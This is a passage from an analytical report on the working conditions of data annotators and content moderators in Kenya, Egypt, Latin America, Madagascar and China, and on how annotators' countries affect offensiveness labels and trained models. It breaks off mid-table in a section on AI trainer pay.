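Fairwork (2025) examined Sama's current annotation business, which employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent workers and reviewed evidence from managers. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. For a 45-hour week, this is about $1.22 an hour, the same as the average for Egyptian platform workers. The salary is above the minimum wage, but Fairwork considers it less than a living wage because Sama's calculation leaves out food for dependants.

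None of Sama's workers in the two countries had a permanent contract, even after several years of work. Between contracts, many waited without pay or benefits to find out whether Sama wanted them back, a practice known as "benching". Some told Fairwork that they worked longer hours and kept quiet about problems because they feared not getting another contract.

Sama scored three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. The drop does not mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave points for promised changes in 2023 but counted only those that Sama had carried out in 2025. It found insufficient evidence that Sama had met seven of its 24 earlier commitments, but it also found improvements, including contracts that now last as long as a worker's project. During the new assessment, Sama made or promised 22 more changes, such as paying workers for compulsory meetings and keeping complaints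 from affecting contract renewals.

Workers whose contracts are tied to a project have little protection when the client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had counted. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried to persuade the client to keep the work there. Malagasy annotation firms also depend on a few large clients.

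### Moderating other countries' posts

Platforms need moderators for particular markets and languages, so a moderator in Nairobi may not review what Kenyans post. Pidoux and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that moderation centres in poorer countries mainly serve English-speaking markets. Platforms assign few or no moderators to many African languages. A threat in one of these languages may therefore stay online even if many moderators work in the country where it was posted.

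Moderators who review posts from their own region may have to apply rules written for English-speaking countries. Such rules can miss a message that is dangerous only in its local context. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the case of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia. In 2021, during the Tigray war, a viral Facebook post alleged that he had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Other users called him a "snake", which a moderator who knew nothing about the war could have taken for an ordinary insult. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

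Pidoux and colleagues write that outsourcing firms encourage moderators to keep their judgements superficial, which makes it hard for them to use their local knowledge. The Venezuelan who labelled hate speech had a similar problem when clients rejected his understanding of insults against Latinos.

Some African content reaches moderators who understand it. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a moderator from Tigray, wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry about reviewing videos of the war and recognising places and people from home. The problem in Ethiopia may therefore have been too few moderators and unsuitable rules, not a complete lack of moderation. Understanding the videos also made the work more painful for Gebrekidan.

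Amare's son is one of three parties suing Meta in Kenya over such posts. They allege that Facebook failed to remove hateful content and that its algorithms spread it. The High Court was due to take up the case again on November 12, 2026.

### Employment files obtained under European law

Many moderators never received copies of the contracts and confidentiality agreements that governed their work. The five union officers tried to obtain theirs under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*.

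Three of the officers sent requests to Teleperformance and two to Sama. The study places the two former Sama workers in Nigeria, but their files contain Kenyan work permit papers, so all the evidence is about jobs in Kenya.

Each worker began by listing the data the employer had collected about them. With help from PersonalData.IO, they asked the firm to confirm that it held such data, then sent a detailed request. If documents were missing, they wrote up to three more times. A sociologist went through the files with each worker separately, and the group then compared the documents the workers had agreed to share. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

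Teleperformance and Sama both first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. Teleperformance argued that the person was a Kenyan citizen whose data a Kenyan subsidiary had processed in Kenya. In *Recommendations to ensure the exercise of data access and portability rights*, Pidoux, Lamrini and colleagues (2025) reply that the GDPR can protect people anywhere if the processing of their data relates to a company's activities in the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

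The firms then handed over some of the files, but this doesn't settle whether the law obliged them to. The workers may not have needed European law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 adopted key principles of the GDPR, but the workers did not test whether a request under that act would also have worked.

| | Teleperformance, three workers | Sama, two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One contract and one appointment letter | Both contracts |
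| Confidentiality agreement | None | Both, one initially missing a page |
| Payslips | A website from which nobody could download them | Some |
| Performance ratings | None | One |
| Wait for first data | Up to 53 days | 36 days |

Teleperformance gave reasons for some of the gaps. It considered emails between workers and managers confidential because of its obligations to clients, and said it deleted camera footage and access logs after 12 months. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the firm had deleted attendance and training records, but in its own list, which Pidoux, Lamrini and colleagues reproduce, the firm says it stores them in encrypted form. If so, it could presumably still have provided them.

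The workers also asked who had received their data. Teleperformance named one company, and Sama named Kenyan government bodies and a travel agency. Neither mentioned the social media companies whose content the workers had reviewed.

One Teleperformance worker had the title "Swahili customer service representative" and was told when hired that the job was only translation, but moderated content. A document describing another worker's duties at Sama never used the words "content moderation" and did not warn about traumatic material. One Sama contract ran for a year at a time, then for a single week, then for three months.

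The Teleperformance contracts set monthly pay at 30,000 and 36,000 shillings, while both Sama workers received 60,000 including an allowance. Workers at both firms could earn a bonus of up to 20% for meeting targets, but the contracts did not specify them.

Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted for five years after a worker left. They covered information about employees and the firm's operations as well as clients' secrets, and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. A former worker might hesitate to tell a union or a researcher even about working hours. According to the organisers of the Data Workers' Inquiry, one worker felt unable to describe her job to her psychotherapist and said she worked in a call centre.

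Documents from four people cannot show how common such terms are, but a firm cannot easily dismiss its own contract as a disgruntled employee's faulty memory. Other researchers could repeat the method, ideally with current workers, whose attendance and performance records are more likely to be available.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers choose their own research questions instead of helping to write a shared questionnaire. They study their workplaces with their colleagues and publish the results in forms they choose, including reports, comics, films and podcasts. The organisers train them in research methods and watch for legal and ethical problems. The Distributed AI Research Institute, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin have funded the project. Its website presents 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and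 Germany, and the project has since grown to nine countries.

This freedom allows for subjects that a standard survey might not cover. Botlhokwa Ranta wrote about mothers and migrants who moderated content at Sama. Roukaya al-Hammada studied Syrian refugees who annotate data in Lebanon. Two workers in France made a comic about pretending to be chatbots for Scale AI.

Michael Geoffrey Asia did similar work in Kenya. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports that Asia labelled pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots, playing characters assigned by an algorithm. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually quit. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. A survey could have recorded the length of his shifts, but it probably would not have covered how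 he switched between characters or what the job did to his marriage.

These inquiries are hard to compare across countries because each author asked different questions. They also rely mostly on workers' accounts. Okinyi's inquiry is about Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks, which closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Kenyan workers say they lost pay they had already earned. Scale AI told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Settling this dispute would require the platform's payment records, like those Posada and colleagues analysed for Venezuela.

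### The union's stake in the findings

The union's officers have a personal and political interest in what they study. All five have left the firms and say they lost their jobs in retaliation for their activism. The union has joined other moderators in legal action against Meta, and the findings could support its complaints to regulators. Its officers helped write the questionnaire, sent it to their own contacts and helped interpret the answers.

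The answers may still be true, but people with a grievance are more likely to join such a network and fill in its questionnaire. We therefore can't use the 54 people who reported high emotional stress to estimate what share of Kenyan moderators suffer from it. Pidoux and colleagues call their study exploratory and say the sample is not representative. Yet they also conclude that poor conditions are "consistent across companies and countries", although only four respondents were outside Kenya, too few to support that conclusion.

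The firms are partly responsible for the lack of better samples. Sama took part in Fairwork's assessment but refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff, so Fairwork had to find workers through unions, other contacts and social media. An outside researcher without such contacts might have found hardly anyone willing to talk.

A biased sample is a serious problem for percentages but matters less for findings that need only one good example. One contract was enough to show that Sama had extended a moderator's employment by a week. A union member who knows that a "call centre" also moderates content can correct the map without knowing how many other centres do the same.

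More evidence may come out in court. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, by Muthoni, reports on a suit for about $28 million against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, by Nabiswa, reports that in November 2026 more than 100 former workers were seeking to hold companies accountable for their working conditions.

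Kenya's government, however, wants outsourcing firms to create jobs. In 2025 parliament was considering a bill that could limit the firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers went to court to challenge it. If the moderators' suits go to trial, judges could examine medical evidence and company records, and Meta and Sama could dispute both in public.

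## Offensive language: the same sentences judged in 21 countries

AI producers choose where to buy data work largely based on wages, languages and existing business links. This choice affects the workers and may also affect the AI system. If a comment offends people in one country but not in another, a moderation tool trained only on one country's labels may misjudge it in the other.

Showing that labels differ between countries is much easier than showing that these differences change how a trained model behaves, and the best-known evidence is about labels.

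### The experiment

Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found social media comments. They published the ratings as *D3CODE* (2024) and analysed them in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024).

The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, with more than 500 people in each. The "Arab culture" region, for example, had 225 people in Egypt, 234 in the United Arab Emirates and 57 in Qatar. The sample also included Argentina, Brazil and China, but not Venezuela, France, Madagascar or Kenya. Everyone was recruited through the same platform and said they read and wrote English well.

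Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. The 4,554 comments came from two English collections that other annotators had already labelled for toxicity. At least three people in each region rated each comment, so every comment had at least 24 ratings, though not necessarily one from every country. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own understanding. All participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire about their moral values.

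Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. Another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments. This selection suits a study of disagreement, but the results probably exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

### Differences between countries and between people

On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender and socio-economic status. The differences were only somewhat smaller among people who had received the definition, so clearer instructions alone may not make annotators from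 different countries interchangeable.

Averages were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese group was unusual because about two thirds of its members were between 30 and 50 years old, but the regional differences remained when that group was excluded.

Ratings varied far more within countries than between them. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points, less than a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, so many people in Egypt must have been more tolerant than many people in Australia.

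But country can still matter in a large dataset, because individual differences tend to cancel out across many annotators, while a shared tendency does not. For the average of *n* annotators from one country, individual variation shrinks to *39.5 / n*, while variation due to country and region stays at 3.6. The two are equal at about 11 annotators, and with 100, individual variation is only 0.4. The label on a single comment may depend mostly on which three people saw it, but a model learns from thousands of labels, in which a national tendency could be visible.

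These percentages also measure only how severe people were overall, so two countries could have the same average and still object to different comments. *D3CODE* therefore also reports a group association index, which divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. If agreement were 0.20 within a region and 0.16 with outsiders, the index would be 1.25. A value above 1 means the group has a somewhat distinct view, but its members may still not agree very much.

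Moral values explained part of the regional differences. People who cared more about avoiding harm to others, or about bodily and spiritual purity, tended to find more of the comments offensive. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values play a "far more important role" than region, but their evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a five-point scale, rated comments only 0.14 points higher, and the figure for purity was 0.05. The 39.5% includes everything that makes one person a stricter rater than another, including how they use the scale.

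They also argue that a person's own values matter more than their country's, because the country's average score for care had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of the country average, 0.27, was larger than that of a person's own score, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to show which matters more.

Requiring participants to know English well could bias the comparison in either direction. Fluent English speakers in Cairo or São Paulo may have more in common with Americans than their neighbours do, which would hide differences between countries. But people reading a second language may miss irony or misjudge the strength of a swear word, which would create differences that have little to do with values.

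### How a majority vote can erase a country's judgement

Producers often collect several labels for each comment and keep the most common one. Suppose 30% of people in country A and 80% of people in country B find a comment offensive. If a share *w* of the annotators live in A and the rest in B, the expected share of "offensive" votes is *0.3w + 0.8(1 − w)*.

| Annotators from country A | Expected "offensive" votes | Majority label |
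|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Not offensive |
| 75% | 42.5% | Not offensive |
| 60% | 50% | Tie |
| 50% | 55% | Offensive |

Most people in B object to the comment, but the final label no longer reflects their view once A supplies more than 60% of the annotators. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where about 75% of workers lived in the United States, would have been well above that level. Hiring more people in the same proportions makes B's view even less likely to prevail. Three annotators may still produce an "offensive" majority by chance, but several hundred are very unlikely to. The model is then trained with the same label for this comment as for one that nobody minded.

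The numbers are invented, but *D3CODE* contains real comments on which majorities in different regions disagreed. Recruiting equal numbers from both countries doesn't solve the problem, because the comment is then labeled offensive although 70% of people in A did not object. A producer could keep a separate label for each country or train the model on the share of people who objected. Someone would still have to decide whether the comment stays online in each country.

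### From labels to trained models

Davani and colleagues also compared their ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic comments. The scores matched the majority view best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and the region that includes China. The researchers suggest this may be because companies recruit many annotators in poorer countries. The comparison does not establish that explanation, because the researchers did not trace where the tool's annotators lived, and the tool was built to detect toxicity, which is not quite the same as offensiveness.

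A better test is to train the same model on labels from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, 2025). They then trained seven language models further on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

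Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Answers were more emotionally aware when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and when they came from White rather than Black participants. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

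So differences between groups of annotators can carry over into a trained model, at least when the model learns from only one group. But Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German annotations, so their experiment does not show that differences between annotators from different countries carry over in this way.

They also tested several ways of combining ratings, which made a larger difference.

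| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote. The number of training examples is unlikely to be the main reason, because averaging leaves one label per answer, as majority voting does, and worked almost as well as keeping all ratings. Having fewer examples may explain the poor result for unanimous ratings, since people disagreed on 85% of the answers. The table is evidence against majority voting, but a lower toxicity score does not mean the model reflects the minority's views.

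Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, come closer to testing the effect of country. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and producers use it to train chatbots. Oh and colleagues took two existing reward models and trained each further on preferences from one of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel or Canada.

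This ordinary extra training raised the first model's average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% for Mexico but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% for South Africa. The second, larger model improved only from 62.6% to 62.9%. The main results do not compare models trained on different countries' preferences, such as Mexico's and Chile's, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of conversation rather than from anything specific to the country.

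Oh and colleagues also developed a method that focuses on preferences the original model got wrong, but gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements. It raised the average similarity between the first model's scores and answers in national opinion surveys from 83.0% to 89.7%. The test covered only four countries, and similarity fell slightly in one of them, Australia. The researchers had left out two other countries because the method had not worked best there.

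The country where a company builds a model is a poor guide to whose views the model reflects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models, and none matched its own country's population best. Google's Gemma 3 matched Chinese profiles slightly better than American ones. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models asked to represent different countries give very similar answers, which differ markedly from those countries' measured values. Averaging many annotators' labels could cause this, but so could the models' training text or the rules their developers wrote.

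### Local languages and tasks with checkable answers

Few studies combine local annotators with text in local languages. For *GENDIS* (2026), Koch, Tonneau and colleagues collected 9,600 comments from popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Many were in local languages or mixtures such as Sheng and Nigerian Pidgin. Three annotators per country decided whether each comment from their country referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally.

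Agreement among annotators within a country was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No two annotators chose the same category for 306 of the 1,623 Nigerian comments about gender (19%), compared with 3% in Kenya and 1% in India. "Man must hustle", for instance, can be a plain description or a stereotype.

Each country had three annotators, so the figures may reflect these individuals as much as Nigeria. But the comments there included Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo as well as Pidgin, so a producer that asks only for "Nigerian annotators" may get people who don't understand some of the material.

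Koch and colleagues also found that models trained on one country's comments often worked less well on another's. This is evidence about model behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' judgement, because the comments also differed in language and content. *Pak3H* (2026), which adapts English tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty for Urdu speakers, leaves the effect of such annotation on models to future work.

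Much data work depends far less on culture. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had 25 annotators and reviewers from five countries check the steps of AI agents operating a computer, deciding, for example, whether a step had completed part of the task. Agreement between independent annotators ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, again on a scale that corrects for chance. It was lowest on whether part of a task was possible, a judgment that depends more on knowledge of the software than on moral values.

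Such high agreement leaves little room for differences between countries, although the study was not designed to compare them. Annotators in different countries probably also differ little when they outline pedestrians or check points on a street map. For these tasks, training and working conditions are likely to matter more to a producer than the country where annotators live.

### Guessing what the client wants

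Commercial annotation may hide differences that appear in an experiment. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It concludes that workers with insecure incomes often give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest opinion could cost them money. The annotators in Buenos Aires who imagined themselves in the client's position are one example. Moderators in Kenya also have to apply rules written for other countries.

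Participants in the 21-country experiment had much less reason to guess what answer a client wanted. They had to pass a check with obviously harmless comments, but the other comments had no client's answer to match. On a commercial project, people in Egypt and China might give similar labels because both are trying to satisfy the same American client. High agreement in such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that annotators share the same opinions. Recruiting in more countries would also change little if the client rejected every unfamiliar judgement.

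AI tools can have a similar effect. Munir and colleagues report that workers who check labels suggested by a model are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. If most annotators accept the same suggestion, their labels will look alike wherever they live.

An annotation tool that requires a computer excludes people who have only a phone, and they may differ from computer users in age, income or education. A dataset could then cover many countries but include only annotators with access to a computer.

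### What AI producers disclose

Outsiders usually cannot check whether one country dominates the labels behind a major chatbot. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six series of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies mostly explained the form of their preference data, such as comparisons between two answers, but said little about how they selected and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data. The survey covers documents up to 2025, so it does not show what companies disclose about their newest models.

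Some papers that introduce new datasets give more detail about their annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences between AI answers, lists the annotators' countries for each type of task, and the mix varies from one type to another.

| Annotators in | General tasks | Coding | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
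| China | None | None | 12.9% |
| South Korea | Under 0.05% | Under 0.05% | 7.1% |
| Kenya | None | None | 0.6% |

A single total for India would not show that its annotators worked mostly on code, where cultural differences probably matter less than in general conversation.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also reports its annotators' countries, India and Nigeria, and their pay of $19.50 an hour, about 16 times the average for Egyptian platform workers. The researchers chose two countries to allow for cultural differences in how people read stories, but only one person from each country judged each set of three stories. Any disagreement could therefore be due to differences between the countries or just between the two people.

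To check whether annotators in one country outvoted those in another, researchers need every individual label together with the annotator's country, not just a list of countries. Koch and colleagues published their separate labels for India, Kenya and Nigeria, so others can see which judgements the majority vote removed.

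## What the cases share, where they differ and what comparison can show

Data workers in France, Madagascar and Venezuela do similar tasks on very different terms. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how far workers are from the AI producer and how embedded they are in lasting working relationships.

### Distance and embeddedness

Tubaro and colleagues use the distance between two places as a rough measure of how much they differ in institutions, culture and language. They argue that workers in the AI producers' own countries can get better-paid tasks and have other jobs to fall back on, while embedded workers have steadier pay and more security. France is close but mostly disembedded, and Madagascar is distant but embedded. Venezuela is distant and largely disembedded, and the researchers found the widest gap in power between workers and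 clients there.

China's data labelling bases are both close and embedded, a combination none of these three cases has. Egypt belongs in two categories, because people who work from home on UHRS or Microworkers resemble the Venezuelans, while the Cairo firms resemble those in Antananarivo.

| | AI producer in the same country | AI producer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly disembedded | French platform workers; Chinese professionals on Siriser and Xpert | Venezuelan and Egyptian platform workers |
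| Mostly embedded | Chinese labelling bases; the Buenos Aires firm's work for Argentine clients | Firms in Antananarivo and Cairo |

The two axes therefore describe working arrangements better than they describe countries. "Madagascar" in the original scheme refers to small firms in the capital and leaves out people who take marketplace tasks in a cybercafe.

Workers' other job options probably matter more than their distance from AI producers, although the two vary together in a comparison of Paris and Caracas. Workers at the Guizhou base in China lived in the same country as B-Tech but had few other jobs to fall back on. American data workers live closest to the largest AI producers, yet *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training and dead-end jobs among their problems.

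Embeddedness combines workers' ties to the companies above them with their ties to each other. Measuring it on a single axis therefore places the Venezuelans, who help each other, near the same end as the isolated French platform workers.

Lasting relations between companies don't guarantee job security for workers, as the layoffs at Sama showed. Strong ties don't always benefit workers either, since some Chinese vocational students could not quit without losing their diplomas.

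### Platform earnings and the minimum wage

One way to compare earnings across countries is to divide them by the local minimum wage. The figures for Argentina and Brazil come from the Latin American survey by Tubaro and colleagues, and those for Egypt from Raymond and colleagues. The Brazilian minimum of about $256 a month is an estimate based on Tubaro and colleagues' finding that respondents' household income averaged $359 a month, about 1.4 times the minimum wage.

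| | Argentina | Brazil | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $58.76 |
| Monthly minimum wage | $174 | about $256 | $147 |
| Earnings as a share of the minimum wage | 48% | 44% | 40% |
| Average hours of data work per week | Not published | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Share if workers could fill 40 hours | Unknown | 113% | 130% |

The three ratios are similar, but they compare part-time earnings with a full-time wage. If Brazilians and Egyptians could work 40 hours a week at the same rate, both would earn more than the minimum. The researchers' separately reported hourly averages are even higher, at 122% of the minimum for Brazil and 144% for Egypt. Low monthly earnings in these two countries therefore come largely from short hours. Some people had another job or children to look after, and others could not find enough tasks. An employee on the minimum wage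 may also get paid leave and social insurance, which platforms don't provide.

The Argentine ratio depends on the exchange rate. Tubaro and colleagues converted the minimum wage at the parallel rate, which suits workers who change their dollars at that rate. At the official rate, the same wage would have been worth about $345 and the ratio would have fallen to 24%, which is closer to what workers who used a bank experienced.

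A high ratio of data-work earnings to the minimum wage can also mean that the minimum wage is worth very little. Venezuelans earned an average of $70 from data work when their minimum wage was under $20, a ratio of more than 350%, but most spent the money on necessities.

The ratios also use averages, which a few high earners pull up. Nearly half of the Egyptians had earned less than about a fifth of the minimum wage in the previous month.

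The Egyptian figures have two further problems. Raymond and colleagues surveyed workers in 2024, but the minimum wage they give in their 2025 report may not have applied at the time. If the minimum had been 6,000 pounds during the survey instead of 7,000, the ratio would be 47%. They also write that men earned an average of $54 and women $49 "in the three months prior" to the survey, which could mean monthly averages or three-month totals. If these were totals, the ratio would be about 12%. Monthly averages are more likely, because more than half of the workers reported earning at least $30 in a single month.

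The ratio also leaves out the delays and fees involved in getting paid. Raymond and Rizk study this problem in *Regulating Digital Platform Payments*, using the survey's 948 responses. An Egyptian who waits two months for $30, or loses part of it to a fee, is worse off than someone who receives the same amount as a wage at the end of the month.

### The map of global flows

The map by Casilli and colleagues uses arrows to show how data work flows between regions, but the evidence behind the arrows varies greatly.

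| Flow | The team's own fieldwork |
|---|---|
| Madagascar to France | Interviews with workers, managers and French clients; questionnaires; visits to firms |
| Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal to Europe | A few interviews with workers |
| Africa to the Gulf and China | Interviews with managers in Egypt |
| Latin America to North America and Europe | Questionnaires and interviews with platform workers |
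| India and the Philippines to Europe and the United States | None; the arrow comes from earlier literature |

Only the link between Madagascar and France has good evidence from both ends. In Latin America, the researchers learned about clients mainly from workers, who see a task and a platform but often don't know who is buying the work. Someone paid by Clickworker may be working for Microsoft, so inferring the client's country from the platform's could give the wrong answer.

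The map also leaves out some known flows. Its African arrow ends in Europe, but Sama employees in Nairobi did work for Meta. Venezuelans solve captchas for platforms that are usually in Russia. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) describes Sapien, which is based in San Francisco, as employing data labellers throughout the world, "particularly in China". Chinese AI labs reportedly buy data work from American firms.

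Casilli and colleagues also suggest judging a country's position by the ratio of highly paid technology workers to data workers. They don't calculate this ratio, and doing so reliably would require a count of data workers in each country.

### Whether data work continues colonial relations

Casilli and colleagues see traces of colonial rule in these flows, noting that Britain ruled India, the United States ruled the Philippines, and European powers ruled much of Africa. They don't claim that data work simply repeats this history. Their example of a direct copy of colonial ties is the link between French-speaking African countries and French AI producers. Latin America fits less well, because its data workers mostly serve North America rather than Spain or Portugal. Casilli and colleagues call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the 19th-century American policy of opposing European intervention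 in the Americas.

Wu and colleagues object that theories of digital colonialism fit China poorly. These theories treat present inequalities as an extension of European colonialism, in which the Global North buys labour from the Global South. China is a leading AI power, but its companies send most of their annotation to poorer regions within the country. These companies also have to serve government aims, including employment, political stability and control over data, sometimes at the expense of profit. Wu and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate even to ask whether China is a new digital colonial power.

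Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias define data colonialism in a way that includes China. According to the Miller Center's *Data colonialism and U.S.-China relations*, they compare data extraction with historical colonialism and describe the United States and China as two poles of colonial power. But taking data from users is different from buying labour, so their definition doesn't explain why a French start-up hires annotators in Antananarivo.

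Inland-sourcing also resembles the international trade in data work in how labour and value move. A Chinese-language essay by Friday Harbor (2026) describes labour moving down to local contractors, schools and platforms, while the value returns to the top as better models and more powerful platforms. The essay draws on fieldwork by Wu and colleagues, so it offers a different interpretation of their evidence, not an independent finding. It also describes the young annotators as people with hopes for their future, not just victims of the system.

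The evidence for a colonial legacy is strongest in Madagascar, where the French language and older business ties both helped bring in the work. Language is therefore one of the ways colonial history still affects who gets the work, rather than a rival explanation. This argument is much weaker for Venezuelans who work for American companies in English.

Bargaining can be unequal without a colonial past, as the competition between B-Tech's inland bases shows. To show that colonial history has its own effect, researchers would have to compare countries with similar wages, education and internet access but different colonial histories.

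What companies owe their workers need not depend on the outcome of this dispute. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational corporations should protect data workers around the world and be accountable for their wellbeing. That demand would be as reasonable for a Chinese company with data workers in a Guizhou village as for a French company with a contractor in Madagascar.

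### Whether data work helps poor countries develop

Supporters hoped that data work would give poor people an income and poor countries a new export industry. Data work is also called "micro-work", a word modelled on "micro-finance", the practice of making small loans to people without access to banks. World Bank researchers thought that small tasks could suit people with few skills, and that remote work would open the market to poorer countries. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, some of the largest gig platforms suggested that they could help lift people out of poverty. The institute interviewed 152 people and surveyed 456 workers for a report on both the risks and the rewards.

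In most of the countries studied, the work has not gone mainly to people with little education. For example, Raymond and colleagues report that 70% of the Egyptian workers had at least a bachelor's degree, although their count of 496 out of 671 comes to 74%. Workers need a computer, an internet connection, some English or French and a way to receive money, all of which are harder for the poorest people to get.

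Some projects reached disadvantaged people. The impact-sourcing firm in Buenos Aires paid its workers too little to lift them out of poverty, but the mothers in Qingjian were well paid by local standards, at least until AI took over many of the simple tasks.

Critics argue that data work wastes skills. An engineer who solves captchas is not designing anything, and Tubaro and colleagues found few prospects of promotion. A supporter could reply that many of these engineers had no suitable job to leave. This reply is strong for Venezuela during the crisis, but showing that the work helped some people cope does not show that it helped the country recover.

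The evidence for national development is weaker. Madagascar's exports of computing services grew by 65% between 2005 and 2019, or about 3.6% a year. The sector made up only about 3% of the economy, and annotation is only part of that sector. Tubaro and colleagues draw on economists who argue that large buyers deliberately keep their suppliers competing, which holds down prices and stops them from moving into better-paid work. The French clients who kept most middle-management jobs for their own people fit this argument.

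Governments also collect little tax from platform work. Argentine workers often did not declare the dollars they earned, and Raymond and colleagues think Egypt loses tax revenue too. This income helps the families who receive it, but it does not fund the universities and networks that made the work possible.

China has gone furthest in using annotation for regional development, while the United States leaves annotation to companies. Wu and colleagues note that the US government attached wage conditions to its funding for chip factories but did not extend them to data annotators at home or abroad. Even in China, nobody has published a study that follows annotators for several years and compares them with similar people who took other jobs. Without such a study, it is hard to know whether data work leads to better jobs or takes up years in which annotators might have found them.

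### Whether specialists are replacing other data workers

Demand for human AI trainers is growing, and not only for specialists. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports figures from the hiring company Deel showing that demand for AI training roles rose by 283% in 2025. Deel counted more than 70,000 workers at over 600 organisations. Their work ranged from basic annotation to expert feedback on medicine and economics. Studies of low-paid annotators may therefore not be describing a disappearing job, even if AI can label simple images and AI producers now want doctors and programmers.

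Advertised pay is far above what the surveys found. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles on December 5, 2026. The median rate was $50 an hour among the roles it used to calculate pay. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) estimates $12 to $25 an hour for beginners and $75 to $200 or more for experts. Mercor recruits AI trainers, so it has an interest in making the pay look attractive. Even its lowest figure is about ten times the Egyptian average of $1.22.

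On AITraining.jobs, 96% of the roles were remote, but only 18% were open to people anywhere in the world. Access also varies between individual advertisements. Inference Jobs' *AI Training Jobs* includes work for Arabic speakers and clinicians, and OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI jobs for training, evaluation, and data labeling* includes a job for biologists. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, an advertisement from December 2026, is for programmers.

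| Job | Hourly pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
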